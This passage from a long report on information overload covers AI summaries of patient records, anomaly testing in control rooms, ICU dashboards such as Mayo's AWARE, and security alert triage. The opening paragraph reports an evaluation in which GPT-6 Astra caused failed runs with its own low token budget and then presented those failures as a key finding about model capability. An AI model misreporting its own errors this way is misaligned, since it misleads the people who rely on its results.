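Tests at the research group Epoch AI are less encouraging. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It reported the number correctly but presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer drew a simple one.

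The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. In research tasks, they struggled to pick out the key findings. These results are better evidence about today's models than the older clinical studies, although research at one organization is a narrow sample of work.

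The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test whose projects are built from thousands of scattered messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks. That figure may exaggerate how badly it did, since small failures add up here too. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84 percent of the time, it would complete only 3 percent of tasks perfectly. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria, which is a much more serious failure.

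The claim that only people can find relevance in context is therefore no longer generally true. The argument that relevance depends on context holds up better. The UC San Diego tool used the same prompt for every department, although an emergency physician and a family doctor need different things from a chart, and Kahl and colleagues think this probably caused some of the omissions. More context could prevent those omissions, but it would not obviously have helped GPT-6 Astra, which already had the information it needed to explain its failed runs.

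To find out why a model's summaries omit important information, a designer can give it the same records twice, once with a general request and once with the reader's role and purpose. If the second summaries omit much less, the model mainly lacked context. If the omissions remain, the model is poor at judging what matters, and longer instructions may not help much.

### Links, questions and spot checks

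Every important statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from. These links make fabrications easier to catch but do little to reveal omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot with 62 patient charts, 85 percent of the summaries scored high for citing their sources, yet 45 percent scored negatively for leaving out pertinent information.

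Software could also use the links in reverse to mark the passages in the record that the summary cites. A reader would then see at a glance that the summary cites nothing from, say, the kidney specialist's notes. This would be better for spotting whole notes that the summary omits than for spotting single sentences, because a summary can cite a note for one fact and omit another from the same page.

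A summary is more likely to contain what the reader needs if she states her question in the request. Instead of "Summarize this chart," a doctor planning a scan with contrast dye, which can be risky for people with poor kidney function, could ask whether the patient can safely have the dye and request every creatinine result with its date. The rise from 0.7 to 1.1 would then be easy to see. But the answer to a narrow question can leave out whatever the doctor didn't think to ask about, so she should also request anything else in the record that is unexpected, unresolved or contradictory.

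A summary should have a fixed line, never left blank, for each fact that readers always need. In their improved prompt, Asgari and colleagues told the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, and to mark the status of a medical problem as unknown if the transcript didn't give it. Readers can check a line such as "Allergies: not mentioned", but they can easily overlook a missing one.

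Someone should also regularly compare a sample of summaries with the full records, and the sample has to be larger than most people would expect. If a reviewer checks 100 needed facts and finds every one in the summaries, the true loss rate could still be about 3 percent, because a process that loses 3 percent of facts would pass this check about one time in 20. At that rate, 46 percent of summaries that need 20 facts would omit at least one. To show with the same confidence that the process loses no more than one fact in 400, the reviewer would have to check about 1,200 facts and find no omissions.

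Few workplaces can do that for every tool, and checking uses up the time that summaries are meant to save. In the Stanford pilot, more than 65 percent of the physicians believed the tool saved them time, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes per discharge summary and was not statistically significant. The reviewer should therefore concentrate on facts whose loss would do the most harm, such as allergies, recent changes in treatment and doubts about a diagnosis. She should also read some notes that the summary never cites. When she finds a serious omission, she should check other summaries for the same kind of fact, since a tool that uses the same prompt for every record may repeat the mistake in all of them.

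## Designing and testing for anomalies

An anomaly is a departure from what the operator expected, such as a leak or a failed sensor. During an anomaly, the operator has to read a record that keeps growing while other people wait for her answers, whereas a reviewer checking a summary works from a source that stays the same. A display that works well in normal operation can be inadequate under these conditions, and testing only normal operation won't reveal this.

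### How a problem escalates

Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe how the demands on operators grow during an anomaly. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A fault spreads from one part of the process to others that depend on it.
2. More readings change and more alarms go off, some because of the fault and others because of its effects.
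3. The operators have more to think about. They weigh several explanations, revise them as data come in, protect the equipment and change their plans.
4. More people become involved. The operators call in specialists, brief them, and warn anyone whose work the fault may affect.
5. The operators have to open more pages, read more messages and check what the automation is doing, just when they have the least attention to spare.

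A tool that takes little of an operator's time on a quiet day can become a serious burden during a fault. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to read each message from a diagnostic program and compare it with her displays. At three messages an hour, this takes half a minute of each hour. If a fault sets off 60 messages in ten minutes, reading and comparing them takes the whole ten minutes.

Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work when the crew has little to do and adds work when they are busiest. Average workload can hide this problem. A system that saves two minutes an hour for 99 hours and adds ten minutes of work in the next hour saves about three hours overall, but those ten minutes may be all the time the crew has to handle an anomaly.

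Woods and Patterson give the example of expert systems, programs that diagnose faults. Operators were reluctant to accept a program's conclusions without reasons, so developers had the programs explain them. The explanation came all at once after the program had finished, whereas people who solve a problem together usually give their reasons as they go. By then the operators were often already dealing with something new, and they had to look away from the process to match the explanation with their other displays. Many ignored the program.

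Developers can easily overlook such failures because escalating situations are relatively rare and operators work around the trouble, for example by abandoning a tool when they get busy.

### A hydraulic leak on the space shuttle

Several minutes into a shuttle launch, a mission controller noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of one of the auxiliary power units. Woods and Patterson divide what followed into three periods but give no clock times. The table gives a rough count of the tasks and conversations they describe.

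| Period | Open tasks | Open conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the drop | **3:** identify the fault, estimate the leak rate, decide whether to abort | **1:** among the controllers for mechanical systems |
| Rest of the ascent | **4:** follow the leak, plan how to learn more about it, protect the power units, choose a new order for shutting them down | **3:** the same, plus the flight director's team and the astronauts |
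| After the first response | **6:** recheck the diagnosis, prepare for further trouble, look for side effects of the new plan, review the docking with the Mir space station, review the return to Earth, bring in extra staff | **6:** the same, plus the controllers of other systems, the engineers who designed the units, and the extra staff |

The controllers settled the most urgent question with a quick calculation, which showed that the leak rate was below a limit the team had set beforehand. Even so, the number of tasks doubled and the number of conversations rose from one to six. Some tasks also conflicted. The safest way to handle the power units was not necessarily the one that would reveal most about the leak, and the team changed the shutdown order to get more information.

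For the first row of the table, a display needs to show the fluid level, its trend and the abort limit. For the last row, people also need to see what the team has concluded, what it has changed and which questions are still open, none of which appears on a display of sensor readings alone.

Shared voice channels made the conversations easier. Controllers of other systems overheard the reports to the flight director and the astronauts, so nobody had to repeat them. St. John and Smallman add in *Getting Back Up to Speed* (2006) that team members also listened for lulls before interrupting one another.

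Extra staff create work before they can help. In software outages, the people who join have to be briefed and have to understand the tasks they receive (ACM Queue, 2019). If four specialists arrive at different times and each needs five minutes of explanation, the person who knows most about the fault spends 20 minutes explaining it. Mission control reduced the time spent on briefing by having on-call staff learn about the mission before anything went wrong. A running list of events and decisions that newcomers can read before asking questions should also help.

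### A reading that hardly ever matters

In the early 1990s, Emilie Roth, David Woods and Harry Pople studied a nuclear accident scenario that is hard to diagnose because the decisive evidence is usually unimportant. It involves the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after a shutdown. This system works at low pressure. While the reactor is running at full power, closed valves separate it from the high-pressure water around the core, so operators normally have little reason to watch it. In the scenario, those valves leak:

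1. Water from the reactor enters the heat removal system, and the pressure and water level in the pressurizer fall.
2. A relief valve in the heat removal system opens and sends radioactive water to a tank inside the containment building.
3. The tank bursts, and radiation alarms go off in the containment building.
4. The heat removal system itself breaks. In one version, water spills into a neighboring building, and in the other it enters another cooling system.

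Up to the third step, the alarms suggest an ordinary leak inside the containment building, and the emergency procedures send the crew to the instructions for that accident. To stop the real leak, the crew has to connect these alarms with the heat removal system and close the right valve.

The first human tests used only one crew of two training instructors for each version. The researchers compared the crews with a computer program that reasoned about the plant. The program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. The instructors looked for explanations mainly when the procedures left them time.

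The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then sponsored a larger study with up to 11 crews at each of two plants. Each crew faced a version of this leak and a second emergency, for 38 runs in total. Most crews did well, and many consulted schematics and alarm printouts to find the leaks. But in every scenario at least one crew, or about one in ten, struggled to find the source of the problem and deal with it.

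A designer who ranks readings by how often operators need them will probably put the heat removal system on a secondary page. If its pressure matters on only one shift in 1,000, a trial with ten ordinary scenarios will almost certainly find nothing wrong with that choice. But in an accident where the pressure matters, the keyhole effect is at its worst because the crew has no obvious reason to open that page.

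The designer could show the tank together with everything that can empty into it, including the relief valve of the heat removal system, rather than crowd the main page with every rarely used reading. When the tank began to fill, the operators would see the possible sources beside it, even if nobody had anticipated this accident.

### Catching up after an interruption

During an anomaly, people keep calling the operator away from her screen. St. John and Smallman divide her recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, remembering what she was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. A reminder note can help her remember what she was doing, but the process in a control room keeps changing while she is away, and the note won't include those changes.

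People are bad at detecting significant changes. In one simulation, users who had only a map of aircraft missed 30 percent of the changes that occurred while they were watching and up to 48 percent of those that occurred during interruptions. In other work, people overestimated their ability to notice changes and underestimated how much an automatic aid would help.

An obvious remedy is to replay what the operator missed. St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested this with 35 people who watched about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft turning toward their ship. Each of the three 15-minute scenarios had about 36 such changes and five interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. People used one of five versions of the display:

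| Version | What people could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | The current situation | 17 seconds to report a change they could watch, 23 seconds for one during an interruption |
| Plain replay | A replay at 20 times normal speed | 22 and 32 seconds |
| Marked replay | The same, with red triangles on changed aircraft | Fewer misses than with the map alone |
| Lasting markers | Triangles that stayed until people reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
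| Change list | A table of changes linked to the map | 1 and 10 seconds, no misses and the fewest errors |

Plain replay was worse than no aid. A two-minute interruption took at least six seconds to replay, and people still had to spot the change among 50 moving symbols. They nevertheless used the replay more than 30 times per scenario, so frequency of use would have been a misleading measure of how well it worked.

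The triangles showed that an aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed. The list showed both. The kinds of change that counted as significant had also been programmed into the list in advance, an advantage it would lack in most workplaces. The experiment can't show how well a list would work if nobody had programmed it to detect the important change.

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues got much less encouraging results in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015). Sixty-two students had to judge whether aircraft were hostile, estimate how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and shoot them down, all at the same time. Half of the four-minute scenarios included a 24-second interruption. Some students had a table of changes, some had a timeline showing when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the rest had no aid.

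| | No aid | Change table | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first action after an interruption | 2.15 s | 2.57 s | 2.95 s |
| Shifts of gaze between parts of the screen in the first 3 seconds | 2.67 | 1.85 | 2.01 |
| Defense of the ship | Best | Not significantly worse | Significantly worse |

Both aids significantly delayed the first action, although the students spent only about 4 to 7 percent of the time after an interruption looking at them. Hodgetts and colleagues suspect that deciding whether to look at an aid takes effort, and that the overloaded students then concentrated too much on the center of the radar. Students without an aid looked around more. The timeline's effect on defense did not depend significantly on whether the students were interrupted, so the extra display may have been a burden throughout.

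Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. St. John and colleagues gave participants one task and a list of exactly what they had to report. Hodgetts and colleagues gave participants three tasks and a table of every change, important or not. To isolate the effect of losing concentration, they also ensured that no aircraft became hostile during an interruption or within 20 seconds of it. A student who ignored the table therefore missed no new threat, so the experiment measured the aid's drawbacks but mostly left out its benefit.

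A fair test would give people several jobs and have something important happen while they were away. Putting the most serious changes at the top of the list or marking them directly on the map, as Hodgetts and colleagues suggest, would also help. They also suggest removing the aid right after the interruption and bringing it back gradually, but this seems doubtful for a list of missed changes, which the operator needs most at that moment.

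### A test procedure

These studies and accidents suggest the following procedure for testing a display against data overload.

1. **Start from real incidents.** Ask experienced operators what turned a routine problem into a difficult one, and build scenarios with the same complications.
2. **Change what matters.** Write pairs of scenarios in which the same reading is harmless in one and decisive in the other. A display that always highlights the reading will do well in only one of them.
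3. **Let one fault hide another.** In the nuclear study's second emergency, a relief valve leaked although its indicator showed it as closed. Pressure fell, but the crews were also cooling the plant, which lowers pressure too, and at least two crews at first blamed the cooling.
4. **Include events nobody has mentioned.** If the instructions tell people to watch for leaks, the test won't show whether they would notice a failed pump. In a test with logs of AI agents, this could be an action that nobody had asked for.
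5. **Make some signs come and go.** Clewley and Nixon (2021), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, tested 65 airline pilots on cockpit events that ranged from typical to untypical, and found that changing signs made the difference between the two larger.
6. **Interrupt and hand over.** Call the operator away for two minutes while something important changes. Later, have a colleague who has seen none of it take over.
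7. **Keep the other work going.** Include the phone calls, routine checks and questions from managers that operators would have to deal with on a real shift.
8. **Compare displays.** Run equivalent scenarios on the old display, with operators of similar experience.

The designer should measure noticing and understanding separately, since people can notice a problem without understanding it, as George Kunder did at Three Mile Island. An operator who says "that pressure looks wrong" has noticed a problem, and she has understood it when she can name the cause or choose the right response. The harmless scenarios show how often she reports faults that aren't there.

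Timing should start when the first sign of the fault appears on any page, even one the operator hasn't opened. Otherwise the result leaves out the time the operator spent not knowing where to look. An average time can also mislead if it covers only people who found the fault. Suppose six of 12 operators find a leak on one display in an average of 60 seconds, and 11 of 12 find it on another in an average of 90 seconds. The second display is almost certainly better for a plant, despite its slower average, because far fewer operators missed the leak.

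It also matters how sure people are when they are wrong. The designer can pause the simulation at a few fixed moments and ask each operator what is happening and how confident she is, from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose three of 12 operators reach the wrong diagnosis with each of two displays. If they are 50 percent confident with one display and 95 percent confident with the other, the second is more dangerous because confident operators are less likely to keep looking or ask for help.

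To test the handover, she can ask the newcomer what is wrong, what the team has already tried and what it still has to decide. The useful measures are how long the newcomer takes to answer correctly and how much of the outgoing operator's time that requires.

Tests should measure the effects of interruptions over short periods. In a study by Hodgetts and colleagues, interruptions had no significant effect on students' decision speed when averaged over whole scenarios, but students made decisions significantly more slowly in the 20 seconds right after an interruption. Questionnaires can't replace such measurements, because the students defended the ship less well in interrupted scenarios but did not report a higher mental load.

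### What a trial with 12 people can show

Experienced operators are hard to recruit, so many trials will be small. Suppose 12 operators each face one unexpected fault, and all of them find it. If the true miss rate were 22 percent, this would still happen about one time in 20, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. A perfect result therefore can't rule out that one operator in five would miss the fault with that display. If nine of the 12 find it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 percent.

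Comparisons are even harder. Suppose the designer gives six people the old display and six the new one:

| Found the fault with the new display | Found it with the old display | Probability of a gap at least this unlikely by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 24% |
| 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6% |
| 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1.5% |

Only the last result is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even a huge improvement in detection, from 50 to 80 percent, would produce a significant result only about 3 percent of the time in a trial of this size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the designer would need 40 to 45 people per display.

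People's confidence when they are wrong is even harder to measure. If three of the 12 are wrong, the average comes from only those three, and one very confident person can change it greatly.

A small trial is more informative when each person uses both displays and the designer compares that person's times. Half the people should start with the old display and half with the new one, because people improve with practice. If 10 of 12 people are faster with the new display, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Testing each person on many events also helps. St. John and colleagues had only about seven people per display, but each person faced more than 100 changes, and the differences were large.

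Neither method works well for testing responses to surprises. Once an operator has encountered one hidden fault, she starts looking for the next, so her second response is weaker evidence of how she would react on an ordinary shift. The designer can mix anomalies with uneventful scenarios and save the most important surprise for people who haven't yet seen an anomaly, but each person still provides only one good test of that surprise.

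Twelve people are often enough to find out how a display fails. A problem that affects a quarter of all operators has a 97 percent chance of affecting at least one of the 12, and a problem that affects one in 20 has a 46 percent chance. The designer can watch the recordings of each failure, ask the operator what she thought was happening, change the display and repeat the test with new people. The designer should save the larger comparison for a version that has held up through several such rounds.

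## Patient records and intensive care displays

Before morning rounds, a clinician starting a shift in intensive care may have to learn about eight patients she has never met. For each patient, she has to find out what is wrong, what changed overnight and what the team should do today. The record holds nearly all of this, but it is long, repetitive and spread over many screens.

### How much there is to read

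Counts of patient data vary because researchers count different things. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* gives an average of 655 recorded items per patient per day in the intensive care units of two English hospital groups. An older study of critically ill children found 1,348, a figure that *Usability challenges with electronic health records (EHRs) during prerounding on pediatric inpatients* still cites. At two seconds an item, reading 1,348 items would take 45 minutes, and reading the data for eight such patients would take six hours. Bedside monitors produce far more raw data. *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research* describes monitors that can send up to 892 channels of data, with new signals every one to five seconds.

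In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analyzed all of the more than 104 million notes that staff at a Pennsylvania health system wrote about adult patients over six years. The median patient record was 4,285 words long, so ten median records would fill about 86 pages. Some records were so long that the mean was 16,826 words, and the records of ten patients chosen at random would fill about 340 pages on average.

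Copied words made up 50.1 percent of this text, and a little over half of them came from the same author's earlier notes. The researchers counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. This method misses paraphrases, so the true share of repetition is probably higher. The share of copied text rose from 33 percent in 2015 to 54 percent in 2020, but part of that rise may be an artifact, because the researchers had no notes from before 2015 to compare with the earliest ones.

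Copying notes makes errors harder to catch. An analyst can check a claim against two independent sources, but three notes that agree about a patient's history may contain one doctor's observation and two copies of it, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the observation was correct.

Doctors have a good reason to copy text from old notes into new ones. A past heart operation, for example, stays relevant for years, and copying that fact into the latest note keeps it where colleagues will look. Steinkamp and colleagues found that most types of note were either repetitive or scattered. Telephone notes contained little copied text, but each added only 42 new words on average, so a reader would have to open about 12 of them to find 500 new words. A ban on copying could therefore replace repetition with scattered information. Steinkamp and colleagues would rather have clinicians edit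 shared documents that keep a history of changes.

### Why the record follows the source

Electronic notes imitate paper charts. Each author writes a separate document for each encounter, so the notes are organized by time and author. Billing and legal requirements also influence how doctors write them. Numbers are also split up, with laboratory results on one page and drugs on another. *Integration of an Intensive Care Unit Visualization Dashboard (i-Dashboard)* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a Taiwanese hospital where staff preparing for rounds had to collect data from about 20 windows and panels.

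A clinician's questions usually cut across these pages. Suppose she wants to know whether a patient is ready to breathe without a ventilator:

| What she needs to know | Where the record is likely to keep it |
|---|---|
| How much help the machine is giving | Ventilator settings |
| How much oxygen and carbon dioxide is in the blood | Laboratory results |
| Whether sedatives are weakening the patient's breathing | Medications |
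| Whether the patient is retaining fluid | Fluid intake and output |
| Whether the lungs look clear | Imaging reports |

The clinician has to open five pages and remember what each one showed, and the pages may not agree. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* found that some screens showed more recent values than others, and that some junior doctors may not have known this.

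Errors also occur when staff relay data from the screen to the team. Lai and colleagues cite a study in which staff misreported nearly 40 percent of the laboratory data they read out on rounds. The teams detected only 7.8 percent of the errors that could lead to a wrong decision.

Pages organized by source are still worth keeping. A pharmacist checking for drug interactions, for example, wants to see all the drugs together. But such pages are a poor starting point for someone who wants to know how a patient is doing.

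### How Mayo Clinic built AWARE

Doctors at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota led the development of a different display, AWARE (Ambient Warning and Response Evaluation). *Novel Representation of Clinical Information in the ICU* (Pickering, Herasevich and colleagues, 2010) says it aims to reduce information overload and medical errors and to improve efficiency. Its designers first found out which data clinicians use, drawing on a panel of experts and on studies of the data that go into decisions. They also interviewed 1,500 clinicians over two years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Mayo Clinic uses analytics to filter out meaningless data for ICU physicians*.

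*Clinical data needs in the neonatal intensive care unit electronic medical record* (Ellsworth, Lang and colleagues, 2014) reports a later survey at the clinic, in which 23 people who cared for newborns rated 98 data items from 0 (not needed) to 6 (absolutely necessary). Daily weight came first, followed by measures of breathing and blood chemistry. The median item scored 4.5, so the ratings gave designers little reason to leave most items out. Supervising physicians gave more very high and very low ratings, while the nurse practitioners and junior doctors who gather the data for rounds wanted a broad range of items.

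The survey asked about "routine" decisions, and one of the lowest-rated items was the QTc, a measure of how long the heart takes to recharge between beats. The QTc is usually unremarkable, but some drugs lengthen it and can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so a doctor prescribing one of them needs to see it. Ellsworth and colleagues acknowledge that unusual situations call for different data.

AWARE's main page for a patient has seven icons, for the brain and nerves, heart and circulation, lungs, kidneys, digestive system, blood, and infection. An icon turns yellow when one of its values is out of range and red when one is far out of range. Opening the lung icon, for example, shows trends in the relevant vital signs and laboratory results, with drug dose times along the bottom. This view covers much of the ventilator question. A separate overview arranges patients by bed location on the ward.

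### From the simulator to the ward

In 2011, Ahmed and colleagues published the simulation trial that Ellsworth and colleagues cite as evidence that AWARE reduces errors. Twenty critical care physicians, from residents to senior doctors, reviewed the records of intensive care patients who were said to be bleeding, and answered questions about them. They used both AWARE and the standard record, in random order. These are the median results:

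| | Standard record | AWARE |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Perceived task load | 58 | 39 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 s | 93 s |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 s | 54 s |
| Errors per physician | 2 | 0.5 |

The gains are large, and the physicians achieved them with an unfamiliar display. But AWARE both left out nine-tenths of the data and grouped the rest, so the trial can't show which change helped. The physicians also knew that the problem was bleeding, and designers can foresee what a doctor will ask about a bleeding patient. The trial did not test whether physicians would notice a second, unmentioned problem.

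*The implementation of clinician designed, human-centered electronic medical record viewer* (2015) reports Mayo's next trial of AWARE, in four working intensive care units that switched to it at different times. Staggering the switch helps researchers separate the display's effect from other changes over the same months. Observers timed how long staff spent gathering data before rounds. The median fell from 12 to 9 minutes per patient, and staff found the work less mentally demanding. This reduction of a quarter was smaller than the reduction of about half in most of the simulation, but it still saves 24 minutes for eight patients.

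In these units, AWARE ran on top of the existing record, so staff could still open the full record if something prompted them to look.

### Dashboards and graphical monitors elsewhere

The Taiwanese trial found an even larger time saving. Staff from every discipline in the unit had helped design i-Dashboard, which put the data for rounds on a few pages. Two surgical intensive care units alternated between the dashboard and the old record every two weeks. With the dashboard, the median time to gather data for a patient fell from 10.4 to 4.6 minutes. The median number of misreported items per round fell from four to zero, and the teams adopted more suggestions from pharmacists, dietitians and respiratory therapists.

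During rounds, the whole team could see the dashboard on a 55-inch touch screen. This probably explains much of the drop in errors, because the presenter could read the values directly and anyone could correct a slip. With the old record, Lai and colleagues had the presenter report aloud from a script. A large screen showing the old pages might have prevented some of the same errors. The trial also covered only 25 patients, and the observers knew which system the team was using. The saving in time is large enough to be credible despite these weaknesses, but it may be smaller in a hospital whose old record is less fragmented.

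Other designers have redrawn the bedside monitor, which conventionally shows each vital sign as a separate number or wave. Integrated graphical monitors combine several readings in one picture, like the configural displays of industrial plants. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* reviews simulator trials of them. In one trial, which covered five breathing problems, a picture of the lungs helped clinicians detect and treat a blocked breathing tube and air trapped in the lungs faster. For two of the other problems, including a tube pushed too far into one lung, they made more wrong diagnoses with the picture than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. A display of the heart helped with heart attacks and heart failure but did not significantly reduce workload.

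The gains depend on the fault. A blocked tube changes the relationship between pressure and airflow, which a picture of the lungs can show directly. Another fault may barely alter the picture or make it look like something else. *A Novel Continuous Real-Time Vital Signs Viewer for Intensive Care Units* cites a review of 17 intensive care displays, all designed for particular diseases or parts of the body. A hospital that adopted several would still need a way to show which one needs attention now.

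An animated figure of the patient can cover more of the body at once. *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* compared such a figure with a conventional monitor in a computer-based test at several intensive care centers. Better information transfer is useful, but greater confidence helps only if the diagnoses are right.

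### Learning what to highlight from doctors

AWARE's designers decided in advance which data to show. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tried to have software learn this from doctors, separately for each patient. King, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information*, began with the records of 178 past patients who had acute kidney or respiratory failure. The experiment went through these steps:

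1. Eleven critical care physicians studied the records and ticked the items they would want when presenting the patient on rounds.
2. For each item, such as blood glucose, a program learned to predict from the rest of the record whether a physician would tick it. Glucose might be relevant for a patient with diabetes and irrelevant for another.
3. The researchers kept the 25 most accurate models and applied them to 18 new patients.
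4. Twelve physicians prepared to present these patients. They saw the ordinary display, the same display with orange boxes around the highlighted items, or the highlighted items alone.

Physicians considered about half of the highlighted items relevant, compared with 15 percent of items highlighted at random. The program highlighted 77 percent of the relevant items among the 25 kinds that had a model, but only 43 percent of all relevant items, because it could not highlight kinds without a model. That 43 percent, the highlighting validity, is roughly three times what chance would give, since the program highlighted about 14 percent of all items.

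Even so, the boxes saved no time. Physicians took 140 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 146 with the boxes. They may have read everything anyway, which would be sensible because the boxes missed more than half of what they needed. The researchers didn't score the presentations, so the boxes might still have improved them.

Hiding the other items cut the time to 115 seconds, although the difference from the ordinary display was not significant at the 5 percent level. When the physicians then saw the hidden data, in 18 percent of cases they made changes that they thought would have had a major impact on the patient's care. For 100 patients, hiding the data would save about 42 minutes and leave 18 serious gaps. The figure of 18 may be somewhat high, because the other physicians had no chance to revise their presentations and might also have improved them. But hiding the data would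 be worthwhile only if the true figure were far lower. King and colleagues say that they wouldn't hide data in a real system.

### What the model does with an unusual patient

The learned models take more context into account than a fixed ranking does, since their predictions depend on the patient's age, diagnosis, drugs and test results. But they leave out rare items. The researchers built a model for a kind of item only if at least 20 patients had it and physicians had ticked it for at least five of them. Only 80 of the 865 kinds of items that a physician could tick in the records met these conditions.

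Suppose a certain test is decisive for one patient in 100. Among 178 patients, the chance that it would matter to at least five is about 3 percent, so the program would almost certainly have no model for it. When such a patient arrives, the test stays unmarked however abnormal the result is, and looks the same as a test the program has classified as irrelevant. A designer could at least mark the items that the program has no model for.

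More training data would help, and eye tracking could supply it without asking doctors to tick boxes. King, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, counted an item as relevant if a doctor looked at it for at least a quarter of a second. Overall, models trained on this gaze data did about as well as models trained on ticked boxes.

But neither kind was reliable. The researchers scored each model by how often it would rank a patient for whom an item was relevant above one for whom it wasn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The 68 models trained on ticked boxes scored from 0.16 to 0.97, with 27 below 0.5. Their 68 counterparts trained with eye tracking scored from 0.12 to 1.00, with 28 below 0.5. Many of these scores are based on only a few patients, so some of the good and bad results may be due to luck.

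Doctors also disagree about what is relevant. When the Pittsburgh group let its models vary by doctor, the models' overall score rose from 0.75 to 0.81. This fits the claim that the meaning of data depends on the observer as well as the patient. But a model that predicts what a doctor will look at also learns what she tends to overlook. If it reproduces her habits, it will be least helpful with the data she overlooks, which is where she needs a second opinion.

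Continuous training could make this worse. Highlights attract the eye, so if the program counts every glance as a sign of relevance, it will rate the items it already highlights as more and more relevant. Unmarked items will get fewer glances and lower ratings. The designer could prevent this by training the program only on sessions without highlights.

She could also add a second kind of mark, independent of anyone's viewing habits, for values that have changed sharply or conflict with a drug the patient is taking. It would produce false alarms, but it could draw attention to a rare problem that the learned model doesn't cover.

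### Do patients do better?

Fierce Healthcare reports that deaths among intensive care patients fell by half after Mayo introduced AWARE. The underlying research compared patients in four of the clinic's units in 2010 and 2014. The share who died in the hospital fell from 7.2 to 6.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The halving appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The average severity score had risen from 49 to 63, and after the adjustment, the odds of dying in the hospital were 55 percent lower with AWARE. If that estimate is right, roughly 12 or 13 percent of the 2014 patients would have died without AWARE, far more than the 7.2 percent who died in 2010. The later patients may have been that much sicker. The share on ventilators fell from 54 to 40 percent, which is evidence against this, although doctors had also begun to use gentler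 ways of supporting breathing. The severity scores could also have risen because staff recorded more data.

The average hospital stay fell from 12.1 to 8.2 days, which is harder to dismiss as chance. But much else can change in a hospital in four years, and the study had no comparison units without AWARE over the same period. The researchers say they can't prove AWARE caused the improvements.

A trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 7.2 to 6.1 percent, and more if it assigned whole units to each display. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Centered Cloud-based Electronic System* describes a planned study of more than 10,000 patients in five hospitals, which would still have been too small to detect that difference. The lack of proof that such displays save lives is therefore weak evidence that they don't.

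Finding data faster does not necessarily lead to better treatment. *When better data meets better design* notes that greater use of electronic records does not automatically improve care. A doctor who saves three minutes may spend them thinking about the patient or answering the phone. Intermediate steps would be easier to measure, such as how soon staff notice that a patient is getting worse or how many abnormal results nobody follows up.

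*Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer trial of AWARE, which should at least show whether the simulator results hold outside Mayo. The plan was for 120 clinicians at four American medical centers to each review two patients with AWARE and two with their own hospital's record. The researchers had completed 113 sessions when the plan was published. The clinicians get only a brief demonstration of AWARE, so any advantage over the record they already use will be more impressive. Some questions require data that clinicians seldom look at, which makes this a harder test than asking about a patient they know is bleeding.

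A hospital choosing a display can run a small version of such a test. It could write two cases that differ only in the patient's drugs, so that a long QTc is a minor finding in one and an emergency in the other. If doctors using the new display catch the emergency less often than those using the old record, the hospital should fix that problem before considering how much time the display saves.

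## Investigating alerts in security operations centers

Analysts in a security operations center watch an organization's computers and networks for intruders. Unlike doctors in intensive care, who know that their patients are ill, they first have to find out whether anything is wrong. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, such as one that looks for specific text or an unusual connection. The first analyst to see the alert either closes it as harmless or escalates it to colleagues, who investigate further. Analysts may never look at a closed alert again, so closing an alert about a real attack is usually a worse mistake than escalating a harmless one.

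### One investigation, from alert to decision

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for about 14 months. The details of the following example are invented, but the lookups come from the paper, and alerts of this kind were common there.

At 14:07 a rule reports that a computer on campus has connected to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Programmers use tunnels to show each other unfinished websites, and intruders use them to get back into a computer they have taken over. The alert gives the time, an internal network address and the name of the tunnel. The analyst has to consult several systems, mostly in order, because one answer supplies the next question:

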